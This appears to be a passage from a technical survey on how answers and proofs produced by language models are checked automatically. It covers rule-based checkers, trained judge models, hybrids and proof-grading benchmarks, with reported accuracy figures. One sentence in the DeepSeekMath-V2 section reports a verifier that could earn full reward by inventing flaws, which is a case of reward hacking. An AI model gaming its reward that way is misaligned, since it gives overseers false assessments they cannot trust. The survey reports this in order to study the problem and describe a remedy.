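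Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face, combines these steps using patterns for extracting answers, a LaTeX parser, normalisation rules, numerical tolerances and symbolic equality tests. It can still fail if the parser misreads the notation or the algebra software doesn't find the simplification. In another example from Huang and colleagues, the reference is C<sub>n</sub><sup>4</sup>, the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model answered n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. These are equal, but the rules rejected the answer. A parser that doesn't support the notation could easily interpret the reference as a variable C<sub>n</sub> raised to the fourth power.

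Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens by taking 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and collecting two responses to each, 8,000 in all. GPT-4o labelled every response by comparing it with the reference. Two people also labelled a sample of 1,000, including 200 from an additional science set, and their agreement with GPT-4o gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. That is high, but even a few labelling errors matter when a checker is wrong on only 5% of correct answers.

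The team then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses from their strongest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision was about 99% or higher on the four mathematics sets. The table gives recall as a percentage.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math (parses LaTeX) | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
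| Math-Verify (parses LaTeX) | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

The paper's average recall of 86% for rule-based checkers matches only the VERL row. The other two checkers average 92% and 93% on mathematics, so parsing LaTeX removes roughly half of the false rejections. All three did worse on Skywork-OR1, which has harder problems. Math-Verify rejected more than half of the correct answers on the science set, where answers are more varied.

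Recall was also lower for stronger models. Math-Verify accepted 92% of the correct answers from the two reasoning models in the study, and a larger share from the weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers the rules misjudge more often. The stronger models therefore lose more marks for correct answers, which can distort a ranking.

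### Judges trained to compare answers

A general-purpose judge can recognise many of the equivalences that rules miss, but running a large model on every response is expensive. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 14 smaller judges, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, for this task alone. Each reads the question, the full response and the reference answer, and outputs only "correct" or "incorrect". This removes the need for a separate extractor, and the judges can handle broken LaTeX or an answer such as "one hundred" in place of "100".

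The training set has 43,204 examples. GPT-4o labelled all the original responses twice, and people checked the harder mathematics and any response on which the two labels differed. The team also made new examples by rewriting existing ones. They replaced option letters with numerals, wrote three to five equivalent forms of each mathematical reference, and rephrased the sentence that states the answer in over 1,000 ways. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on their test set.

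| Checker | Multiple choice | Mathematics | Short answer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 53.8 | 86.7 | 71.9 | 29.7 |
| xVerify 0.5B | 97.9 | 94.6 | 97.5 | 99.6 |
| xVerify 3B | 97.4 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 99.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 97.4 |

Math-Verify is designed for mathematics, so the other columns mostly show how it performs on tasks it wasn't meant for. The comparison with GPT-4o is more interesting, because the smallest xVerify judge could run on an ordinary computer. But the test set included answers rewritten by the same methods as the training set, which probably helped xVerify. On a second test set, drawn from seven benchmarks not in the training data, xVerify 0.5B scored slightly below GPT-4o (95.5% against 96.2%), and xVerify 3B was about level with it. Grading the first test set with GPT-4o cost $13.09, or about a fifth of a cent per answer, so the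 saving matters mainly to people who grade millions of answers.

### Rules first, then a judge

When a rule-based checker's acceptances are 99% correct, there is little point in checking them again. The hybrid that Huang and colleagues tested therefore lets the rules' acceptances stand and sends only the rejections to a judge. This costs less than judging everything, and its recall is easy to work out:

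recall of the hybrid = R + (1 − R) × r

Here R is the rules' recall, and r is the share of wrongly rejected answers that the judge restores. On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify had a recall of 87.7%. The best judge in the study restored 84% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected, which gives a combined recall of 0.877 + 0.123 × 0.84 = 98.0%. The measured recall was 97.6%.

That judge was general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the General-Reasoner project. Huang and colleagues compared it with nine others on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. When a judge guessed at random, 17% of the answers it accepted were correct, which implies that about one in six of the rejected answers was correct. On average across the four mathematics sets, general-verifier recovered 86% of these correct answers, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct. An untrained DeepSeek model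 of the same size recovered 49%, and 68% of the answers it accepted were correct.

Adding even that weaker judge raised average recall from 93% with Math-Verify alone to 96%, but lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.0%. Most of the drop in precision came from Skywork-OR1, where the share of wrong answers among those accepted rose from 1.2% to 4.6%. Without Math-Verify, the judge accepted only 76% of correct answers, partly because small models can overthink a simple match.

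The hybrid was also a better source of rewards. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each checker, the model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks with the hybrid and 55.0% with Math-Verify alone. Training with the hybrid took about a quarter longer. But high accuracy on a fixed test set did not ensure that a judge stayed reliable when the team trained a model against it.

Researchers still use this design with much stronger judges. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) tests models that can use mathematics software. It first compares answers symbolically, then has Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash vote on any that the symbolic comparison rejects. The researchers also inspected 30% of the cases that reached the judges and treated their own verdicts as correct. This is a sensible precaution because the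 three judges may make the same mistakes.

### Two benchmarks called VerifyBench

In 2025, two groups published separate benchmarks for testing answer checkers, both named *VerifyBench*, and scores on the two are not comparable. The benchmark by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) covers many kinds of answer from many models. The one by Li, Li and colleagues (2025) uses university-level and competition questions in four sciences, and its responses are much longer.

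| | Yan and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,000 responses, plus 1,000 in a hard set | 3,989 responses |
| Subjects | General, logical and mathematical reasoning | Mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology |
| Source of responses | 22 models (18 for the hard set) | One model, QwQ-32B |
| Share that are correct | 50% (29% in the hard set) | 45% |
| Highest accuracy on full responses | 95.8%, Qwen3-32B (hard set: 72.6%, GPT-4o) | 91.1%, Qwen3-14B |

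Yan and colleagues divide the main set equally among numbers, expressions, multiple-choice answers and text. GPT-4o judged 94.8% of the numerical answers correctly, but only 87.1% of those that contained several values, and 78.1% of equations. Judges often rejected an answer because its values were in a different order from the reference or a formula wasn't simplified. Without the reference, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, which fits what Krumdick and colleagues found about judges without references.

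The hard set consists of answers that split five strong judges three to two. Of its 1,000 answers, 709 are wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o did barely better, at 72.6%. It was not one of the five judges, who were bound to do badly on the set because their disagreements defined it.

Li and colleagues found much larger differences between subjects. xVerify 8B accepted 96.5% of correct answers in chemistry but only 55.8% in mathematics, far below what its developers' own tests suggest. General-verifier, by contrast, accepted 93% of correct answers overall, but its accuracy was only 79%, which means it also accepted about a third of the wrong ones.

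General-verifier did best in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, but Li and colleagues tested it in a different setting. They gave every judge the prompt written for xVerify and full responses averaging 4,553 tokens. When they limited the judges' output to 8 tokens, general-verifier returned no valid verdicts, because it writes out its reasoning first. A judge's published accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will do with another prompt or another kind of response.

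### What newer checkers add

Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, propose entirely replacing symbolic comparison with a judge. They show cases in which the symbolic checkers of two popular evaluation frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, fail on answers in unfamiliar forms. These failures are a good reason to add a judge, but a weaker reason to remove the symbolic checkers, which need almost no compute and seldom accept a wrong answer.

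Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, instead use a model to write better rules. They observe that equivalence can depend on the question. For example, 1 + 3.14 cannot replace 1 + π in an exact calculation, but it may be fine in an applied problem that calls for a rounded value. Their system runs a judge on 5,000 labelled examples and groups its recurring mistakes. GPT-5.5 then proposes rules to prevent them. One rule accepts "6.79" for a torque of 6.79 Nm, but only if the question has already fixed the unit and the response gives a single final number.

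Each rule can accept, reject or abstain. Before adding a rule, the system tests it on similar examples where it should not apply, then on the whole set, and discards it if it causes any new mistakes. If every rule abstains, GPT-5.4-Mini judges the answer. In the hybrid of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, every answer that the rules reject goes to the judge.

AutoVerifier averaged 93.1% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 91.3% for the same judge and prompt without the rules. The rules alone decided 32% of cases and always matched the benchmarks' labels. Writing such rules takes care, since a small set of generic shortcuts tried for comparison introduced 15 new errors in 502 decisions. The advantage over other recent checkers is slight. On the main set from Yan and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues beat the best earlier result by 0.15 points, or three answers in 2,000.

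Better judge models account for most of the progress since 2025. On the hard set, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 90.3% with the benchmark's original prompt, nearly 18 points above GPT-4o's result. The new rules and prompt added only about two points. Benchmarks like these may soon have little left to measure. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 of the remaining disagreements between their system and the labels, and attributed 53 to labelling problems or ambiguous questions.

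Results for Math-Verify also depend heavily on the setup. Yan and colleagues report 45.9% accuracy on their main set, and Zhao and colleagues report 67.0% on the same benchmark. The lower figure is odd because half of the answers are wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would score 50%. This could be because answers the tool couldn't parse counted as errors even when rejecting them would have been right.

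### When rules are enough

Rules are enough when the possible answers are few or simple and the models reliably put them where the extractor searches. Whole numbers and option letters in a fixed format usually qualify. Huang and colleagues recommend rules alone only where both precision and recall are high, and a hybrid elsewhere. Reading a random sample of the rejected answers quickly shows which case applies. If many are correct, the rules need extending or a judge should check the rejections.

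A judge is most useful for names with several accepted forms (such as NaCl and sodium chloride), answers in free text, lists whose order doesn't matter, and quantities whose units depend on the question. It needs the question and the reference. If the extractor often returns the wrong part of the response, the judge also needs the full response, because it can't recover a correct answer that the extractor left out. A sample of the answers it accepts also needs checking, because most of a hybrid's new errors occur there.

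Sometimes a judge is too lenient for the task. It may accept "216 months" for 18 years, which the Norwegian law benchmark *norregel* counts as wrong. A strict rule works better in such cases.

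## Grading a written proof

A correct answer can come with an argument that doesn't prove it. One olympiad-style problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. o3 tried functions of the form g(x) = ax + b, found that only g(x) = 5x worked, and gave it as the unique solution. The answer is correct, but o3 didn't rule out functions of any other form, which is the hard part of the problem. Competition markers would give this solution little or no credit, as Luong, Hwang and colleagues note in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which presents the IMO-Bench benchmarks.

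### Right answers without valid proofs

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured how often models reach the right answer with an invalid proof. Their corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models, which 13 people with olympiad experience marked as correct or incorrect. For 112 problems from competitions that mark only the final answer, the team kept responses with the right answer and the markers read the reasoning. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although the two models had similar accuracy on final answers alone.

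Some of this gap could be marking error. When two people marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies each was wrong about 5% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Errors at that rate could explain a good part of Gemini's gap, but not o3's. The standard was also fairly lenient, because a proof counted as correct if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points in a competition. A stricter standard would have widened both gaps.

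Of more than 1,700 incorrect model-written proofs that the team analysed, only 114 included an acknowledgement of failure, and 109 of those came from o3. A marker therefore has to find the problem in almost every incorrect proof without a warning in the text.

### Reference solutions and marking schemes

Olympiads grade proofs from 0 to 7 to reward partial progress. Besides the problem and the proof, a grader may receive a reference solution, which shows one valid approach, and a marking scheme, which lists the points for each step and the penalties for particular flaws. Neither is meant to exclude other approaches. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) uses a grading prompt that describes the marking scheme as advisory and instructs the model not to require the same order, lemmas or technique.

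Writing a grading scheme for every problem takes time, so *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft the schemes from reference solutions. Experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and high-quality.

One scheme covers a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). A polynomial P of degree n has a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. For some k < n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root. The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. A proof could follow this solution but state the last fact in the table without proving it.

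| Step | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to the case n = k + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove each root in turn, which gives n polynomials, and show that two of them have a zero coefficient in the same position | 2 | 2 |
| Show that removing both of those roots leaves a polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row | 2 | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots | 2 | 0 |

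This proof gets 5 out of 7. The scheme also caps the grade at 5 if the last step is flawed, so the grade is the same whether or not that step is correct.

ProofAutoGrader, which Luong and colleagues built from Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives one of four grades: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for substantial progress and 0 for anything less. Under its prompt, a proof missing a major component can't get 6. The same proof would therefore get 1 if the guidelines for this problem list one of its completed steps as substantial progress. It would lose 2 points for the gap under the first rubric and 6 under this one, so with a pass mark of 5 it would pass only under the first.

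### What each document adds

Ma and colleagues tested this on 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 competition problems. Five experts graded the proofs. When more than one expert graded the same proof, their grades were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. Six models then graded the proofs with and without the extra documents. The table gives each model's average error in points, followed by its average bias, which is positive if the model gave higher grades than the experts.

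| Grader | Neither document | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
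| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

Without a marking scheme or a reference solution, every model graded too generously. The marking scheme helped far more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme made all six models more generous than they were with the scheme alone, and it reduced the error only for o3, though most of these changes are within the margins of error.

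Schemes may help partly because the experts used the same ones. A scheme shows how these experts divided up the points, which is useful even if it doesn't help the model find mistakes. This would also explain why Dekoninck and colleagues found that a reference solution made no significant difference when models only had to mark proofs correct or incorrect. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) saw the same difference between judging correctness and assigning points. Without a scheme or a reference solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro was good at telling complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it almost never gave fewer than 3 points, even to proofs that deserved none.

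Partial credit is useful for choosing between proofs as well as for reporting scores. When ProofGrader, the best grader from Ma and colleagues, chose one of 16 attempts at each problem, the chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points. Proofs chosen by a pass-or-fail grader averaged 2.48 points, and those chosen using the experts' grades averaged 4.62.

### Model graders against experts

Luong and colleagues compared ProofAutoGrader's grades with experts' grades on 840 proofs by 14 models, covering 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. The correlation between the two graders' average grades for each model was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

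These figures support using the grader to rank models, but they are weak evidence of its accuracy on single proofs. Averaging over 30 problems cancels many individual errors, and a grader that gave every proof one extra point would have the same correlation. In a separate test, models sorted 1,000 proofs into four grades without a reference solution or guidelines. The best model, o3, matched the experts on 54.0% of the proofs, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. The lack of these documents and the lack of averaging probably both contributed to the weaker result.

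Luong and colleagues also give examples of ProofAutoGrader's mistakes. In one proof, a model wrongly derived B ≥ C from A ≥ B and A ≥ C. ProofAutoGrader accepted the step, but the human marker gave the proof 0. Another proof used an approach that the guidelines didn't cover, and its main lemma was missing a condition. The lemma follows immediately when the condition is added, so the human marker gave the proof 6. ProofAutoGrader gave it 0 because the lemma was false as written.

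*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers university mathematics rather than olympiad problems. Five models attempted 272 problems in ten areas, producing more than 1,300 proofs. A team of 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs from 0 to 1. Where possible, two experts worked on each problem, and a third settled disagreements. Seven models graded the same proofs. A grade of 0.9 or more counted as a pass.

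The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', partly because its errors offset each other. It accepted 39.6% of the bad proofs and rejected 12.3% of the good ones, so out of every 100 proofs it wrongly passed about 13 and wrongly failed about 8. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the strongest judge overall, still accepted 38.0% of the bad proofs.

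The grading scale isn't the main cause of this leniency, because Gonzalez and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked the judges for a plain pass or fail. The pass mark may still explain some of it. In a subject like analysis, many proofs were sound in outline but contained a subtle gap, and a judge that slightly overrates such a proof will pass it.

Naturally occurring errors vary a lot in kind and severity. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, controlled for this by planting errors themselves. They started with correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems, picked a random target grade for each new version, and added subtle flaws meant to lower the solution to that grade. Two human graders scored the resulting 48 faulty solutions with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76.

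None of the 20 models in the study matched that figure. No model reached 0.70 even with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53. The documents helped on average, but GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did better without them because they often couldn't follow the reference solution. These scores are rough because the study used only 48 solutions to six problems, but they are consistent with Luong and colleagues' test, where models also struggled to grade proofs one at a time.

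### Why some graders are too harsh

In a university course, a model made the opposite mistake. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had a graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system built from o3-mini grade each of 30 student answers to a five-part proof question. On the quality of the solution, the two assistants chose the same rubric item 86.7% of the time. The model agreed with the graduate assistants 67.3% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.7%. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed 93.3% of the time, but the model agreed with either of them only 33.3% of the time.

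The model often found real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the assistants did. It also took marks off for missing steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's. However, the model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with an assistant. When two assistants disagreed, it was often because one had missed a mistake.

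o3-mini was already an old model by 2026, but newer ones can be too strict as well. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, grade about 28 discrete mathematics exams. Their first prompt demanded explicit evidence and complete justification, and it led to harsh deductions. A second prompt gave credit for valid ideas even when the notation or wording was poor. This brought all six models closer to the human grades. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the exam total fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, for example.

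The second prompt also made Gemini worse at ranking the students. The correlation between its totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. Sapkota and Murshed wrote the second prompt after seeing how harsh the first one was in preliminary grading, so the second may not help as much on another exam.

Differences in what a proof may leave out could explain why models are too generous in some studies and too harsh in others. The assistants knew which steps their students could skip, but the model's rubric apparently didn't specify them. The same thing seems to have happened in *QEDBench*. Experts in complex analysis often accept unstated steps in standard calculations, and DeepSeek-V3 graded 0.14 lower than they did in that subject, though it graded up to 0.20 higher than experts in another. In combinatorics, where proofs often depend on a new construction, Llama 4 Maverick graded 0.36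 too high. A judge that deducts for omitted routine steps but misses flaws in unfamiliar constructions would be too harsh in complex analysis and too generous in combinatorics.

The intended reader matters for the same reason. The unproved fact in the polynomial example follows quickly from Descartes' rule of signs, a standard result about real roots. A specialist might let it pass, while an olympiad marker would want to see it proved. *QEDBench* had a rubric for each kind of reader. The expert rubric allowed steps that would be trivial to a specialist, and the course rubric penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. When GPT-5.2 Pro switched from the expert rubric to the course rubric, its correlation with the human experts fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had used the expert rubric, so the correlation should have fallen further if the model had followed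 the course rubric closely.

Differences in the proofs themselves probably matter too. Models tend to write polished proofs even when the reasoning is wrong, and a grader that misses the error will be too generous. A student's proof may be untidy and incomplete but still mostly right, so a grader that takes every omission seriously will be too harsh. The scale also has an effect, because grading errors can only lower the score of a perfect proof and only raise the score of a worthless one. The student and model studies differ in all these ways, so it isn't possible to say how much each difference contributes.

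The grade also depends on which model does the grading. When Ospanov and colleagues gave four models the same 48 solutions and marking schemes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded about 0.6 points too low on average, while Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi K2.5 graded between 1.4 and 2.2 points too high.

### How much the remedies help

A single reference solution is of little help in grading a proof that takes a different approach. RefGrader, built by Mahdavi and colleagues, starts with several solutions from an online forum. It groups them by approach, finds the group most similar to the proof and uses that as the reference. It then breaks the reference into its main ideas, divides 7 points among them and grades the proof. The table shows agreement with human graders, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, on two sets of proofs. One is from MathArena, a site that tests models on recent competitions,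 and the other uses problems from the IMO shortlist.

| Method | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| No reference or rubric | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Closest reference, no rubric | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Closest reference and a basic rubric | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Closest reference and the best rubric | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement came from the rubric. The best rubrics either gave more points for ideas that are hard to think of or rewarded proofs for reaching the same intermediate results as the reference. Mahdavi and colleagues didn't compare the closest reference with a fixed one, so their results don't show how much it helps to choose from several references. Much of the extra work is needed only once per problem, because the system can reuse the groups and rubrics for later proofs.

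Grading the same proof several times helps less. When Dekoninck and colleagues took the majority verdict from five runs, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 90.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 85.4% to 88.1%. Combining ProofGrader's runs gave an average error of 0.93 points, compared with 0.96 for the best single run. Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from averaging, except with one version of their rubric.

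Training a model on human grades can help more, at least on similar problems. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,733 proofs from their corpus, and its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. On undergraduate problems, which they had almost entirely left out of the training set, it rose only from 72.1% to 75.0%.

MABGrader, from Ospanov and colleagues, has a model argue for every possible grade before it settles on one. The model first writes a justification for each grade from 0 to 7. Then, acting as a judge, it rates how fair each justification is on a scale from 1 to 5, which the system converts to a score between 0 and 1. After rating all eight justifications once, it spends another eight rounds on whichever has the highest priority at the time:

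priority = average score + c × √(2 ln t / N)

Here t is the round number, N is how many times the model has already rated that justification, and c sets how strongly to favor justifications it has rated less often. The model therefore mostly rates justifications for grades that seem plausible, but it can return to one that got a low first rating by chance. This is a standard method for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which someone has to find the best of several options by trying them.

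The next table compares MABGrader with ProofGrader's prompt, run once or 16 times with a majority vote. It gives the quadratic weighted kappa on the 48 solutions with planted errors.

| Model | One run | Majority of 16 | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

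Ospanov and colleagues report an average improvement of 26.4% over the majority vote, which is the mean of the four graders' relative gains. The average kappa rose by about 0.10. The strongest grader gained nothing, so the method mainly helped weaker graders catch up, and all four remained below the human figure of 0.76. Kimi K2.5 stayed far below the others even though its average bias fell from 2.2 points to 0.2, so many of its individual grades were still too high or too low.

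MABGrader needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, and RefGrader needs at least one correct solution to build its rubric. Olympiad organisers usually produce solutions and marking schemes alongside the problems, though Ma and colleagues couldn't always find official solutions. A new theorem usually has no reference proof, so the grader has to check whether each step is valid without one.

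## Checking a proof step by step

A step in a proof is valid if it follows from earlier steps and established results. Sun illustrates this with the proof that √2 is irrational, which assumes that √2 is a fraction in lowest terms and derives a contradiction. The same argument can't prove that √4 is irrational, because √4 is 2, so any attempt must contain an invalid step. In Sun's hypothetical attempt, the invalid step is step 3.

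| Step | Claim | Depends on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | √4 = a/b, where a and b are positive whole numbers with no common factor | Assumption | Allowed |
| 2 | a² = 4b² | 1 | Sound |
| 3 | a is a multiple of 4 | 2 | False |
| 4 | a = 4k for some k, so b² = 4k² | 2, 3 | Follows, but inherits the error |
| 5 | b is even | 4 | Follows, but inherits the error |
| 6 | a and b share the factor 2, which contradicts step 1 | 1, 3, 5 | Follows, but inherits the error |

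Most step-by-step checkers work in roughly the following way.

1. Split the proof into claims small enough to test one at a time.
2. Record what each claim depends on, including earlier claims, facts given in the problem and outside theorems.
3. Test whether each claim follows from its premises, taking those premises as true for the moment.
4. Take a second look at any suspected flaw. Here, a = 2 and b = 1 satisfy step 2 but not step 3, which confirms the flaw.
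5. Combine the verdicts. One confirmed flaw is enough to reject the proof if the conclusion depends on it.

### False, unsupported and inherited errors

A step can also be true but unsupported. The proof that √2 is irrational uses the fact that a whole number with an even square is even. Stating this without a reason leaves a gap in the proof, and whether the gap matters depends on the acceptance standard.

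When models read a solution straight through, they are poor at spotting inherited errors, which are sound steps that rest on a faulty premise. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, had models classify the steps of solutions to school-level problems. On solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o recognised 13% of the inherited errors and Llama 3.1 70B recognised 12%. The team then had each model list the premises of every step and check the step against those premises only. Any sound step with a faulty premise automatically counted as an inherited error. With this method, GPT-4o recognised 45% of the inherited errors and Llama recognised 58%, but the share of correct steps that Llama recognised fell from 97% to 89%. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview, and the researchers disagreed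 with its error labels in 5 of the 71 samples they checked.

Benchmarks differ in how they treat inherited errors. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts every step derived from a mistake as wrong. By that rule, a checker that flagged only step 3 in the √4 example would miss three of the four wrong steps, even though it had found the only real mistake. Other benchmarks require a checker to find only the first error, which can also mislead, because that error may be a harmless slip in notation. The experts who labelled the 888 proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* therefore read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix.

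Unsupported claims can be hard to notice because they often sound like background knowledge. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three questions from First Proof, a set drawn from mathematicians' unpublished research. All eight relied on an important claim with no valid support. In one, the model called a false claim "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and reasoned correctly from there. An automatic search for such phrases, followed by a judge, identified the problem in only four proofs. In the other four, the model had used a real theorem or method where it didn't apply, without drawing attention to it.

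Writing out every premise makes these claims easier to catch. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, rewrite a solution as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change between states needs a citation, a computation or a fact from the problem to justify it, so a hidden premise appears as an unjustified change. On 95 proofs with planted errors, judges who checked these changes caught 94.7%, compared with 83.2% for judges who read the whole proof. The difference was largest for hidden premises (90.6% against 62.5%), and there was none for arithmetic mistakes or misapplied theorems. Results may be weaker on natural errors, which Mukherjee and colleagues found harder for models to catch than planted ones.

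Some errors don't show up in any single step. Saldivar and Slivinski mention misreading "at most" as "at least" at the start of a proof, and using a term whose meaning gradually changes during the proof. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee describe a geometry answer in which a model correctly smoothed a surface near each corner but never showed that the pieces fitted together.

### How small error rates add up

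Suppose a checker wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent. The chance that it flags nothing in a sound 50-step proof is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, so it has about a 64% chance of flagging at least one step. To keep that chance to 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 1,000. A longer proof raises the chance of a false flag without a similar rise in the chance of catching an error, because a proof with one false step has only one original mistake to find.

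A second look at each flag can help a great deal. In the second row of this hypothetical table, it clears 90% of the wrong flags and confirms the rest. In the third row, it clears 60% of them, confirms 10% and leaves 30% undecided, and the checker abstains when at least one flag is undecided and none is confirmed.

| Rule for a sound 50-step proof | Accepts | Abstains | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
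| Reject on any flag | 36.4% | – | 63.6% |
| Reject only on a confirmed flag | 90.5% | – | 9.5% |
| Same, but abstain if a flag stays undecided | 66.9% | 23.6% | 9.5% |

Rechecking the steps a checker has flagged can wrongly clear some that really are false. If the checker first caught 80% of false steps and the recheck cleared one in ten of those, the final catch rate would be 72%. Letting the checker abstain avoids a forced guess, but somebody still has to deal with the undecided proofs.

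Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) say in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. They first rewarded a verifier only for giving proofs the right score, so it could earn full reward while inventing flaws. They then trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. Adding its verdicts to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, without changing the accuracy of its scores. The second model also supplied those quality ratings, so they aren't independent evidence. The team used a similar procedure to label new proofs automatically. A proof got a low score only if enough analyses reported flaws that a second check confirmed, and full marks only if that check confirmed no flaws. They discarded the rest or sent them to experts.

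Many wrong flags are objections to things that a human reader would let pass. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about conventional omissions or harmless notation. Saldivar and Slivinski's system has a filter that overrides a rejection only if every objection is trivial.

A checker can also reject a bad proof for the wrong reason. In *AdvancedMathBench*, models' average rejection rate for invalid proofs was 12.3 percentage points lower when they also had to give an adequate reason.

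Repeating the check leads to more rejections, whereas confirming flaws leads to fewer. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* recommends rejecting a proof if any one of several checks finds an error. The trained verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* accepted 81.4% of valid proofs in a single run, so if its mistakes were independent across runs, only about 19% would have passed all eight runs. In fact, 79.4% did. The runs evidently made mostly the same mistakes, which also limited the benefit of repetition, since the share of invalid proofs rejected rose only from 77.0% to 85.0%. These figures come from just 94 proofs.

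### Hard2Verify

*Hard2Verify* tests checkers on proofs by strong models. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps and marked 780 wrong. To count as correct, a step had to be both true and properly justified. Over half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no wrong steps.

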